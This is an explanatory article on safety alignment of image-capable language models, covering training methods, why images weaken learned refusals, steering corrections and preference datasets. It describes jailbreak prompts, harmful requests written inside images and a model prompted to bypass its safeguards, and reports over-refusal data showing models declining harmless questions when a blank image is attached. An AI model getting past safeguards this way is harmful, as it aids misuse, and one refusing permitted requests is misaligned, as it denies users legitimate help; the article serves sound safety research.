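# Safety alignment of multimodal large language models: preventing undesired behaviour without losing capability

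## How image-capable language models are built and what aligning them for safety means

A multimodal large language model, or multimodal model for short, takes images as well as text and answers in text. For example, a user can show it a circuit diagram or a page of homework and ask about it. Safety alignment is training meant to make such a model avoid helping with harmful requests while still answering legitimate ones. Text-only models go through the same kind of training, but images make it harder because adding a picture can lead a model to answer a request it would refuse in text alone. Training that fixes this often makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Developers therefore need to fine-tune the model (train a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data) in a way that removes harmful answers while keeping useful ones.

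### From pixels to tokens

Software splits text into tokens, which are words and word fragments. Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every later step operates on those vectors. The model can therefore also process an image that has been converted into vectors of the same length as the token vectors. Most multimodal models do this conversion with two parts, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026). A vision encoder, a network already trained on images, turns the image into a grid of vectors. A connector, usually very small, then converts these to the length the language model expects. The text-trained language model that receives them is called the language backbone.

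LLaVA, an open research model from 2023, shows this design in a simple form. Its second version, LLaVA-1.5, takes an image 336 pixels on a side, which its encoder divides into 24 rows of 24 squares, each 14 pixels on a side. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that this produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, which the connector converts to vectors of 5,120 numbers. The backbone reads these in one sequence with the vectors of the user's question and writes its reply one token at a time. The first LLaVA used a single matrix as its connector. LLaVA-1.5 replaced it with a two-layer network, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports improved multimodal performance. Qwen3-VL, described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), still has an encoder, a connector and a backbone, but its connector merges each two-by-two block of visual vectors into one token, and further connectors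 feed features from three depths of the encoder into the backbone's first three layers.

Once the encoder, connector and backbone are joined, they need further training to work as a usable assistant. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the backbone could use the image vectors. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the connector and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images with suitable replies.

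Liu and colleagues had few human-written examples, so they used a text-only version of GPT-4 to generate conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions from image captions and lists of objects with their coordinates. These examples teach a model to answer questions about images, and none of the three kinds is meant to teach refusal. But the second stage of training changes the weights of the backbone, which store any refusal behaviour learned earlier.

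### Adding vision to a finished model, or training on both from the start

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes that many multimodal models, like LLaVA, add vision to a language model that has already learned from text alone. The alternative is to train one network on text and images together from the start. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) use "native" only for models trained this way, without a pretrained language model or a pretrained encoder. They trained 457 models to compare designs and found that native models without a vision encoder did about as well as those with one. Their models had at most about 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so the result may not hold for much larger systems.

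Model developers use "native" more loosely. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes its model as native because it was trained jointly on roughly 15 trillion mixed tokens of text and images. But that training started from Kimi K2, a language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and the finished system still uses a vision encoder and a connector. The survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts both Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL as native, though neither would qualify under Shukor and colleagues' definition.

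Whether a model has an encoder is also separate from whether it was trained on text first. Google's Gemma-4 12B has no encoder. It cuts an image into squares of 48 pixels and passes the raw pixel values through a single linear step. Harwath and colleagues gave it the same image with different text and compared the image's vectors at each layer. Through the first 12 of its 48 layers, the vectors hardly varied with the text, much as if a separate encoder had produced them. The text began to affect them only after that.

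For safety, the order in which a model's components are trained probably matters more than which components it has. A backbone that learned to refuse harmful requests before it was trained on images learned to do so from text alone. The safety experiments in *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a framework for aligning multimodal models, used LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, all of which joined an encoder to an existing language model. Applying their findings to models that learned from text and images together requires some extrapolation.

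### Training a model towards the wanted replies

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest procedure. Trainers collect prompts with good replies, and each training step raises the probability the model assigns to the next token of the good reply. Visual instruction tuning is one example. For safety, trainers add harmful requests paired with refusals and, ideally, harmless requests that look risky paired with real answers. The model learns by imitation, and the data contain no bad replies and no measure of how much worse one reply is than another.

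Preference learning supplies that comparison. People (or another model) see two replies to one prompt and pick the better. A reward model then learns to give each reply a score that fits these choices. In the standard form, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set out for text-only models, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the scores:

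P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training lowers the average of −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)) over all the pairs, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

Reinforcement learning puts the reward model to work. The model in training, which this literature calls the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply, writes answers to a stock of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model is only an estimate, though, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to drift into strange replies that score well for no good reason. The usual guard is a KL penalty (after Kullback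 and Leibler, who defined the measure of distance that it uses). Instead of the score alone, training maximises the average of

R(reply) − β · log(probability now / probability in the starting model)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 2.3β for a reply that has become ten times more likely than it was under the starting model. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point. The penalty protects the starting model's undesired behaviour as much as its skills.

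Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, serves the same purpose without a reward model. The best policy for the penalised problem above gives each reply its starting probability times e^(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The reward therefore equals β times the log ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that is the same for every reply to the same prompt. That term cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's, so DPO puts the log ratios straight into the pairwise loss and trains the policy on the recorded pairs, without sampling new replies. This needs less computation and is simpler to run. DPO takes only one ranking per pair, however, so a trainer who has separate rankings for helpfulness and safety must merge them or choose one. Ji and colleagues, who ran DPO as a comparison method, trained it once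 on each ranking.

### Two ways to fail

Harmful compliance means giving substantive help with a harmful request. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, usually because it looks risky. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a bathroom shelf that holds bleach, painkillers and a toothbrush mug. Nothing in the picture is harmful. Three questions about it call for different treatment:

| Question about the photograph | Right response | Model that refuses everything | Model that answers everything |
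|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these things should a parent move out of a toddler's reach? | Answer | Over-refusal | Correct |
| Can I clean the mug with the bleach, and how well must I rinse it? | Answer | Over-refusal | Correct |
| A request for help in secretly making a flatmate ill with something on the shelf | Refuse | Correct | Harmful compliance |

The model that refuses everything rejects the one harmful request, but it also rejects both harmless ones, so nobody would want to use it. The other model answers all three. The image is the same in every row, so a rule that reacts to bleach in a picture cannot separate the harmful request from the harmless ones. In other cases the text may be innocent and the harmful content may be in the image, so the model has to judge the two together.

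Researchers usually report harmful compliance as an attack success rate, a term from security testing. Ji and colleagues define it as the proportion of replies that are unsafe, and use OpenAI's GPT-4o to label them. Refusals lower this rate, but so do irrelevant replies and gibberish, since they don't help anyone do harm. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate, which is the proportion of a separate set of harmless prompts that the model declines.

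The other common measure is the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's reply to the base model's reply to the same prompt. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Ji and colleagues again use GPT-4o as the judge and report separate win rates for safety and helpfulness.

Win rates are relative, so a model can have a high win rate on safety and still fail most of the time. This could happen if the base model gives harmful help in 80 cases out of 100 and the trained model in 60. "Helpful" also has a narrower meaning in this work than in everyday speech. Dai and colleagues asked people to rank helpfulness without regard to harm. In their example, a full, well-organised answer to a question about how to become a serial killer should rank above a refusal on helpfulness and below it on safety. A high helpfulness win rate on harmful prompts therefore doesn't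 prove that a model has avoided over-refusal.

### What should survive, and the aim in words

Capability includes both helpfulness in conversation and accuracy on general tests of images and text. A model can remain friendly and forthcoming while it misreads more charts. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, for example, uses MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and the visual mathematics tests MathVista and MathVision. The mathematics tests also require reasoning through several steps, which can suffer even when simple recognition does not. Skill with plain text also counts, since the Qwen team expects a multimodal model to match its text-only counterpart on language tests.

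Training aimed at one of these can improve or worsen the others. The Kimi team measured text-only performance before and after a round of reinforcement learning on visual tasks. Scores rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2, a test of work with long texts. The developer reported these figures for its own model, and the training was unrelated to safety. Still, the results suggest that fine-tuning does not always reduce capability, and that developers need to measure side effects rather than assume them.

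Safety alignment aims to make replies as helpful as possible while keeping harm at or below a set limit, called the safety budget. If helpfulness and safety were instead added into one score, enough helpfulness could offset any amount of harm. Dai and colleagues formulated the task with a limit for text-only models. Ji and colleagues, at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, extended it to multimodal models as a min-max problem, in which the policy pushes a quantity down while an adjustable weight on harm pushes it up. This formulation has no separate term for reasoning or accuracy on general tests. They count only as far as the reward model's helpfulness score reflects them, so a model could stay within the budget, gain in measured helpfulness and still get worse at reading a graph.

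## Why safety learned from text carries over poorly to images

The language backbone of most multimodal models learned to refuse harmful requests before developers connected it to a vision encoder. That training carries over only partly to images. If it carried over fully, developers would need little further safety training after adding them. Researchers have offered several explanations. Training on images may erase some of what the backbone learned. An image may push the backbone into an internal state where it no longer refuses, even though the earlier training is intact. Refusal may depend much more on words than on pictures. Some requests are also harmful only in combination with a picture, which text training never covers. All of these can be true of one model, but they need different remedies, and their relative importance seems to have changed as models have improved.

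### Training on images can erase earlier safety training

Visual instruction tuning changes the underlying language model without training it to refuse harmful requests. Earlier work on text-only models found that fine-tuning on even a small amount of text could weaken safety training, and *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) raised the possibility that harmless image-and-text data would do the same.

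Lee, Kim and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a safety-trained text model, in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024). They used classifiers to remove every example with unsafe text or an unsafe image from LLaVA's training data, then trained the model on the rest. When they gave it harmful requests in text alone, its attack success rate had risen from 10.4% to 54.4%. The input contained no image, so the loss of safety must come from the changed weights. The loss was larger on WildJailbreak, a test set that includes disguised requests (from 10.9% to 58.1%), than on SorryBench, which mostly states them plainly (from 6.5% to 26.2%). General helpfulness in text stayed about the same.

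The model also refused fewer harmless questions. Its refusal rate fell from 68% to 19.6% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look risky, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The starting model refused far too many of these questions, so some of the caution it lost was excessive. Refusals of harmless questions fell by 48 points and harmful replies rose by 44, which suggests that the model became less inclined to refuse in general. It may still have been able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

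Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, compared three other multimodal models with their own backbones. They used 40 questions from eight prohibited areas, with and without jailbreak prompts (text that tries to talk a model out of refusing), and labelled 1,800 replies by hand. All three models gave harmful answers more often than their backbones did. For LLaVA-1.5, the difference was 6% on plain questions and 27.5% with a jailbreak prompt. But every test of a multimodal model included an image, if only a blank one, so these results cannot separate damage to the weights from the effect of having an image in the input.

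If lost training were the whole problem, teaching refusal again in text should restore it for images too. Lee and colleagues in effect tested this on a second model, built the same way from the text model Tulu-2 7B. They trained one copy with DPO on text-only safety comparisons from Dai and colleagues' work on Safe RLHF. They trained another copy on safety comparisons that include images.

| Further safety training | Harm rate, text only (%) | Harm rate, text and image (%) | Refusals of harmless questions (%) |
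|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| Text-only comparisons | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| Comparisons with images | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

Training on text-only comparisons cut the harm rate by 24 points on text requests, but by less than 5 on requests with images. Training on comparisons with images lowered the rate on both, but refusals of harmless questions nearly tripled. The two datasets contain different questions, so the images may not explain the whole difference. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests in text but still answer similar ones that come with an image.

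### An image shifts the backbone's internal state

Even after visual instruction tuning, LLaVA-1.5 refuses most harmful requests in plain text, but it often answers them when a picture is attached. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) showed this with VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless picture. The text states the whole request and the picture adds nothing to it, which is a weakness in many safety datasets but useful here because it isolates the effect of adding a picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered unsafely 61.5% of the time with the picture, 5.5% with a written caption instead, and 1.9% with the request alone.

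The weights were the same in all three conditions, so erased safety training cannot explain the difference. The content of the picture cannot explain it either, since 56.9% of replies were unsafe with a blank image and 57.2% with a picture blurred with random noise. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B showed the same pattern with fewer unsafe replies, 31.8% with the picture and 0.7% with the request alone. On a second set, made up of 330 jailbreak prompts, the difference for the 7B model was smaller, with 21.5% unsafe replies with a picture and 12.7% without.

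Liu and colleagues examined how an image changes the backbone's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. They took the hidden state at the last token of the input, where the model begins its reply, and plotted it in two dimensions for each kind of input. Inputs with an image, even a blank one, formed one group, and inputs without an image formed another. The backbone had learned to refuse from text-only inputs, so its refusal may not work reliably for hidden states outside the text-only group.

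Their correction, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), moves the hidden states back. It assumes that an image adds useful information to the state and also an unwanted shift, and that a meaningless image produces only the shift:

h(request, image) = h\*(request, image) + α · [h(request, blank image) − h(request)]

Here h is the state that the model actually has, h\* is the state it would have without the unwanted shift, and α sets how strong the shift is. Solving for h\* gives the correction:

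h\*(request, image) = h(request, image) + α · [h(request) − h(request, blank image)]

Suppose one coordinate of the state is 2 for the text alone, 5 with a blank image and 6 with the real picture. With α = 1, the corrected value is 6 + 2 − 5 = 3. The correction removes the 3 units that any image would add and keeps the 1 unit that comes from this particular picture. CMRM does this in every layer while the model generates its reply, without changing any weights.

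Computing the shift separately for each request reduced unsafe replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 61.5% to 3.15%. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. Using a single average shift for all requests took less computation and reduced unsafe replies to 5.4%. When the correction strength α was set to 2, the states moved too far from those the backbone normally works with, and the replies got worse.

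Reversing the shift restored refusal without retraining, which is good evidence that the shift causes much of the harm on these requests. But the capability tests contain few questions that a cautious model would wrongly refuse, so they would not reveal whether CMRM also increases over-refusal.

The correction works less well against a wider range of attacks. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, reran CMRM on a variant of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that it lowered the average unsafe rate only from 50.4% to 45.2%. It helped most when the text stated the harmful request. On tests with harmful content in the image and harmless text, it made little difference or raised the unsafe rate, in one case from 59.0% to 62.8%. This is probably because CMRM moves the state towards the one the text alone would produce,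 and a harmless text gives the model no reason to refuse.

Yang and colleagues also asked when the separation between images and text arises. They measured this modality gap by comparing the mean and spread of the image vectors with those of the text vectors at each layer, adding up the differences over all layers and taking the logarithm. Models with a larger gap after pretraining, the stage that trains only the connector, tended to give more unsafe replies once training was complete (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation was similar for the gap after fine-tuning (0.71). But with only five models, neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.88.

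Their second experiment is more informative because it changes the gap directly. During pretraining they added a penalty for distance between image and text vectors:

total loss = captioning loss + c · average of ‖v − t‖²

The average covers every pair of an image vector v and a text vector t from the same example, and c keeps the penalty from outweighing the captioning task. The average unsafe rate fell from 50.4% to 44.8%, while the average score over ten capability tests fell from 49.6 to 48.5. The backbone alone, given only text, had an unsafe rate of 12.4%, so the penalty removed only about a seventh of the difference. Two other models improved more, by 9 and 24 points. The modality gap therefore seems to contribute to unsafe replies, but narrowing it during pretraining leaves most of the increase in unsafe replies, at least for LLaVA-1.5.

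### Refusal depends more on words than on pictures

Newer models cope much better with a harmful request that merely has a picture attached. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using 472 harmful requests and varying the image and the text separately. The text was either the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral request about the activity in the image. The eight image conditions included no image, a blank image, a harmful picture, and an image showing the harmful request as written text. This gave about 11,300 inputs for each model, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal.

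Five of the ten models refused the explicit harmful request more than 90% of the time, regardless of the image. The results varied far more with the neutral request, where only the image could reveal the harm. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models.

| Model | Harmful text, no image (%) | Harmful text, harmful picture (%) | Neutral text, harmful picture (%) | Neutral text, harmful words in image (%) |
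|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

The ten models refused harmful pictures paired with the neutral request 10% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. They refused harmful words inside an image 62% to 100% of the time, and every model refused the words more often than the picture. A model that can read text in an image apparently treats it much like typed text, so the refusal it learned from text still applies. But a picture conveys intention less exactly than a sentence does, so some of the difference may come from ambiguous pictures.

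In eight of the ten models, harmful words in the image also led to more mistaken refusals than a harmful picture did. A refusal was mistaken when the user's question was harmless and had nothing to do with the image.

Li and colleagues then looked for the neurons (individual values inside a layer) that refusal depends on. Using causal tests, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model for text, with an average of 88, which is less than 0.01% of the total. When they ran the same tests with harmful pictures, they found between zero and nine. The text neurons accounted for 43 percentage points of refusal on average when the request was explicitly harmful, and 20 points when the harm was only in the picture. The visual neurons had no consistent effect on new images. When these models refuse a harmful picture, they seem to rely partly on what they learned from text.

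They also counted directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Text refusal was concentrated in about five directions, while visual safety was spread over at least 50. In Qwen2.5-VL, the model with the fullest published figures, five text directions accounted for 5 points of refusal and 100 for only 7, so the text result levels off at a very small effect. For images, one direction accounted for 30 points and 50 directions for 53. Visual safety does involve more directions by this measure, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds because the text effect is so small and a large part of visual safety depends on one direction.

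Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not prove that all visual safety is diffuse. One dataset, BeaverTails-V, supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures used to search for neurons. Models usually refuse the 472 requests in text, so the results may not apply to requests that models handle less reliably. GLM-4.1V refused so few of the pictures in the search that finding no visual neurons in it is weak evidence that it has none.

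The difference between text and images appears both in the six models that add vision to a finished language model and in the four that their developers call natively multimodal. Learning from text first may therefore not be the only cause, although some models called natively multimodal also began as text models.

### An image can also make a model refuse more

Attaching an image can make models refuse more harmless questions, the opposite of what LLaVA-1.5 would lead one to expect. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested hosted models, which users reach through a developer's service. They gave the models harmless questions that look risky, first as text alone and then with the same blank white image attached to each. The image raised the refusal rate from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini, and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5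 Flash-Lite. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

The image mattered much less for ordinary requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2% of clearly neutral instructions with or without it, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate rose by more than 2 points. The extra refusals therefore mainly affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. The first 100 risky-looking questions dealt only with deception and harassment, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 300 questions from ten categories and found the effect was spread across subjects.

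Some uninformative images raised refusal more than others. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a black image drew 22 points more refusals than a white one. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a large blank image drew 16 points more than a small one. Refusing more often when an image is attached might make sense if people attach images more often to harmful requests, but that would not explain these differences. Longer inputs did not cause the increase either, because padding the text to the same length did not raise refusal. An instruction to disregard the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in the three affected hosted models.

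Three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, showed no significant increase in refusals of harmless questions. However, Qwen3-VL-8B showed a rise of about 30 points when Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves with no filter, so the extra caution can come from a model's weights rather than from filters added by hosted services. Across three generations of the same model family, the rise was 8, 1 and 28 points, from oldest to newest. Only the last was statistically significant, so the extra caution appeared recently in this family. Li and colleagues saw something similar in the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, which refused 85.6% of explicit harmful requests in text alone and 95.6% with a blank image.

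The added caution does prevent some harm. On a matching set of harmful requests, the blank image cut the harm rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to zero. The reductions for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were 5 and 6 points. Whether this is worth the extra refusals depends on how common harmful requests are. If a share π of requests is harmful, the trade breaks even when one harmful reply is as bad as k wrongful refusals, where

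k = ((1 − π) / π) · (rise in wrongful refusals / fall in harmful replies)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the second factor is 51/18, or about 2.8. If one request in a hundred is harmful, k is about 280, so the extra caution is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful reply justifies refusing about 280 legitimate questions. That could be reasonable for the most dangerous subjects, but it is hard to defend for most others.

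The blank image raised the harm rate of two other open models, Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81% and LLaVA-1.5-7B by 39 points, in line with the CMRM experiments. An image with no content can therefore make a model more likely to refuse or more likely to comply, depending on how its developers trained it.

### Harm that arises only from the combination

A harder case is a request whose text and image are each harmless alone but dangerous together. *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who uploads a photograph of a chlorine disinfectant and a toilet cleaner and asks how much of each to use together. The photograph is ordinary and the question contains no suspicious words. But the two products give off toxic chlorine gas when mixed, so a model that just works out the quantities could poison the user.

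To respond safely, the model must read the labels, work out that the user intends to mix the products, recall what happens when they are mixed, and give that more weight than the literal question. The question contains no harmful wording to trigger a learned refusal. Refusing without explanation would also be a poor reply, because the user probably means no harm and may go ahead anyway. The most helpful reply warns against mixing the products and explains how to use them separately.

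Ordinary safety training seems to protect less well against harmful combinations of inputs than against cruder attacks. Lee and colleagues added safety examples that included images to the visual instruction tuning of LLaMA-2 Chat. The resulting model had harm rates of 0.4% and zero on two tests that put harmful content in the image, but 39.5% on SIUO ("safe inputs but unsafe output"), which tests harmful combinations of safe inputs. When they instead trained on the safety examples after the visual tuning, the SIUO rate fell to 7.2%, but the model refused 73.2% of harmless text questions. The lower SIUO rate may therefore owe more to general caution than to any understanding of the combinations.

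Cai and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in reasoning. They argue that a model needs several steps to reach a safe reply, and that one wrong step, such as concentrating on quantities instead of chemistry, can make the reply unsafe. To train models to avoid such errors, they built a dataset called SSUI ("safe semantics but unsafe interpretation"). They started with about 25,000 harmless images and had AI agents write harmless questions that become risky when paired with the image, along with the reasoning that exposes the risk. After automatic checks and human revision, 4,779 examples remained.

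Their training method generates several continuations of each example's reasoning, labels each by whether it reaches the safe answer, and trains the model to prefer the good continuations at every step. On VLSBench, a cross-modal safety test, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 20.5% to 67.4%, compared with 69.5% for GPT-4o and 79.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method also did better than supervised fine-tuning and DPO with examples from the same dataset, which gives some support to the idea that the reasoning steps matter. All of the tests measured safety, so they don't show whether the model kept its general skills.

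### Which older claims still hold

In 2024, researchers had good evidence that even a blank image could break a model's safety training. The table shows how often several models answered harmful requests sent as text alone and with a blank image. For the models Li and colleagues tested, every reply that was not a refusal counts as an answer. The three studies used different requests and judges, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

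| Model | Text alone (%) | With a blank image (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9 | 56.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| Pixtral-12B | 48 | 81 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 20.8 | 28.2 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.3 | 14.8 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.0 | 1.5 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.5 | 1.8 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 0 | Zhang and colleagues |

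The large increases come from LLaVA-1.5 (2023) and Pixtral (2024). Gemma-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026, became safer with the blank image. It is therefore no longer generally true that any image breaks safety, although some fairly recent models, such as GLM-4.1V, still lose a little safety.

Writing a harmful request inside an image is also less effective than it used to be. Yang and colleagues tested a LLaVA-1.5 variant that answered such requests unsafely 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the request was in text alone. But the models in Li and colleagues' study refused most harmful words in images, even though the accompanying text was neutral.

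Older findings about harm in the picture itself have held up better. Several recent models still answer about half of the neutral requests that come with a harmful picture, and GLM-4.1V answers about nine in ten. Harmful combinations of pictures and text probably remain difficult too, but the evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 models, and newer ones may have improved.

These changes affect how much we can learn from experiments on older models, including the Safe RLHF-V experiments. Ji and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5, which complies with so many harmful requests when an image is present that almost any increase in caution improves its safety score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already becomes too cautious when it receives an image, so the same training would probably make it wrongly refuse more requests without making it much safer.

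## Preference data and the two scoring models

To reduce harm without increasing over-refusal, trainers need separate measures of how useful and how harmful a reply is. The reward model is trained on preference data about helpfulness, and the cost model on preference data about safety. The cost model gives each reply a harm score, with zero as the line between safe and unsafe.

### Why one label cannot serve two aims

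Take the photograph of the bathroom shelf again, with a request for help in secretly making a flatmate ill. Three possible replies rank differently on the two measures:

| Reply | Helpfulness, ignoring harm | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed plan | 1st | 3rd |
| A refusal that explains the danger and suggests ways to settle the quarrel | 2nd | 1st |
| A refusal with no explanation | 3rd | 2nd |

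A labeller asked whether the plan or the bare refusal is "better" has to weigh harm against help. Another labeller may weigh them differently, and the labels do not record their reasons. A model trained on such labels cannot distinguish a reply that lost because it was dangerous from one that lost because it was badly written.

Dai and colleagues compared single overall preferences with separate rankings for helpfulness and safety on text-only replies. Their annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The separate labels are still noisy, since two people guessing at random between two replies would agree half the time. The gap was clearer in the researchers' own spot checks, where they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the single ones.

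They also trained a model on the single labels with ordinary reinforcement learning. It became more helpful, but its safety improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The two models differ in training algorithm as well as labels, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

With separate labels, individual labellers no longer decide how much harm to accept for a given amount of help. The developer makes that decision once, for all prompts, by setting the safety budget.

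### SPA-VL, a large dataset with a single label

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multimodal dataset of 100,788 examples that uses a single label. The researchers searched LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images, for pictures matching 53 kinds of harm. Google's Gemini models wrote three prompts for each image: an easy question, a harder question and a statement. Twelve models supplied the replies, including a version of Gemini prompted to bypass its own safeguards, which ensured the data contained some bad replies.

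OpenAI's GPT-4V then chose the better of two replies, considering harmlessness and helpfulness together. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the team kept only the pairs where both verdicts matched. When GPT-4V declined to judge a pair because the content was too harmful, Gemini chose instead.

An automatic safety classifier rated 11.7% of the preferred replies and 42.2% of the rejected ones as unsafe. These rates add up to 54%, so at least 46% of the pairs contain two replies the classifier considered safe. In those pairs, the preference label must reflect helpfulness or finer differences in safety, and the data do not record which.

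People who checked 530 pairs of each prompt type agreed with GPT-4V's judgements on 94% to 98% of them, far more often than Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other. The comparisons were probably easier, because Zhang and colleagues took the two replies from models with different safety levels and dropped pairs on which GPT-4V's judgements were inconsistent.

### How BeaverTails-V was made

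Ji and colleagues created BeaverTails-V to provide separate labels for multimodal models. It has about 32,000 prompts, each with an image and a pair of replies. The prompts cover nine main categories of harm:

- national and public security
- health and safety
- physical and psychological harm
- privacy
- discrimination and harassment
- betrayal and deception
- false and sensitive information
- disturbing content
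- sexual content

These divide into 20 sub-categories, such as cybersecurity threats, animal abuse, and financial and academic fraud.

GPT-4 proposed search terms for each category, and people revised them. The team used these terms to search Yandex for images, then removed unsuitable images by hand over several rounds. Ovis1.6-Gemma2-9B, an open multimodal model, then wrote eight prompts for each image. If the team kept all eight, the dataset contains about 4,000 images.

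Five models supplied candidate replies. The team picked one reply at random and paired it with the reply that differed most in meaning, as measured by a small text model. This avoids pairs of near-copies, which would teach a scoring model little. The five models seldom wrote short refusals, so the team added some from a sixth, Phi-3.5-vision, at a rate of 4%. Otherwise, the scoring models would have been trained on few short refusals, which safety training makes common.

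Each pair has one label for the more helpful reply and another for the safer one. Each reply is also marked safe or unsafe, and unsafe replies are graded minor, moderate or severe. The underlying safety scale runs from −3 (extremely harmful) to 3. Basic refusals score 0 or 1, while replies that also give warnings and advice score 2 or 3.

This scale encourages models to explain their refusals, but it also makes the safety label partly a measure of helpfulness. Ji and colleagues' instructions for GPT-4o as an evaluator use the same range and reserve the top scores for detailed arguments against doing harm. They don't make clear how to score a plain, correct answer to a harmless question, where there is no harm to argue against.

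The images have severity grades too. For dangerous behaviour, skateboarding in a public park counts as minor, stunts at dangerous heights as moderate, and cliff jumping without safety gear as severe. Ji and colleagues introduced grades because annotators focused on different parts of an image and reached different conclusions about it. They do not report how often annotators agreed once they had the grades, so it is hard to know how much the grades helped. The grading guide also does not fully match the list of sub-categories, for example because it has no entry for pornography.

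### How much of the labelling people did

The name Safe RLHF-V includes "human feedback", but people seem to have worked mainly on the images:

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Search terms | GPT-4, with revisions by people |
| Choice of images | Yandex search, with filtering by people |
| Severity grades for images | People, described as experts |
| Prompts | Ovis1.6-Gemma2-9B |
| Replies | Five multimodal models, plus refusals from Phi-3.5-vision |
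| Helpfulness and safety labels for replies | Probably GPT-4o, mostly or entirely |

The last row is an inference. Ji and colleagues introduce this step by arguing that GPT-4o is as accurate and consistent as human annotators, but they do not say how many pairs it labelled or how many people checked. As evidence, they cite a study of text-only chatbots that predates GPT-4o, and they do not report comparing GPT-4o with human annotators on their own image-based pairs.

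Dai and colleagues used human annotators for the text-only data. Their contractor tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers. The researchers then rechecked at least 10% of every batch. Even so, annotators found it hard to rank helpfulness without considering harm, so the team had to write a guide with examples.

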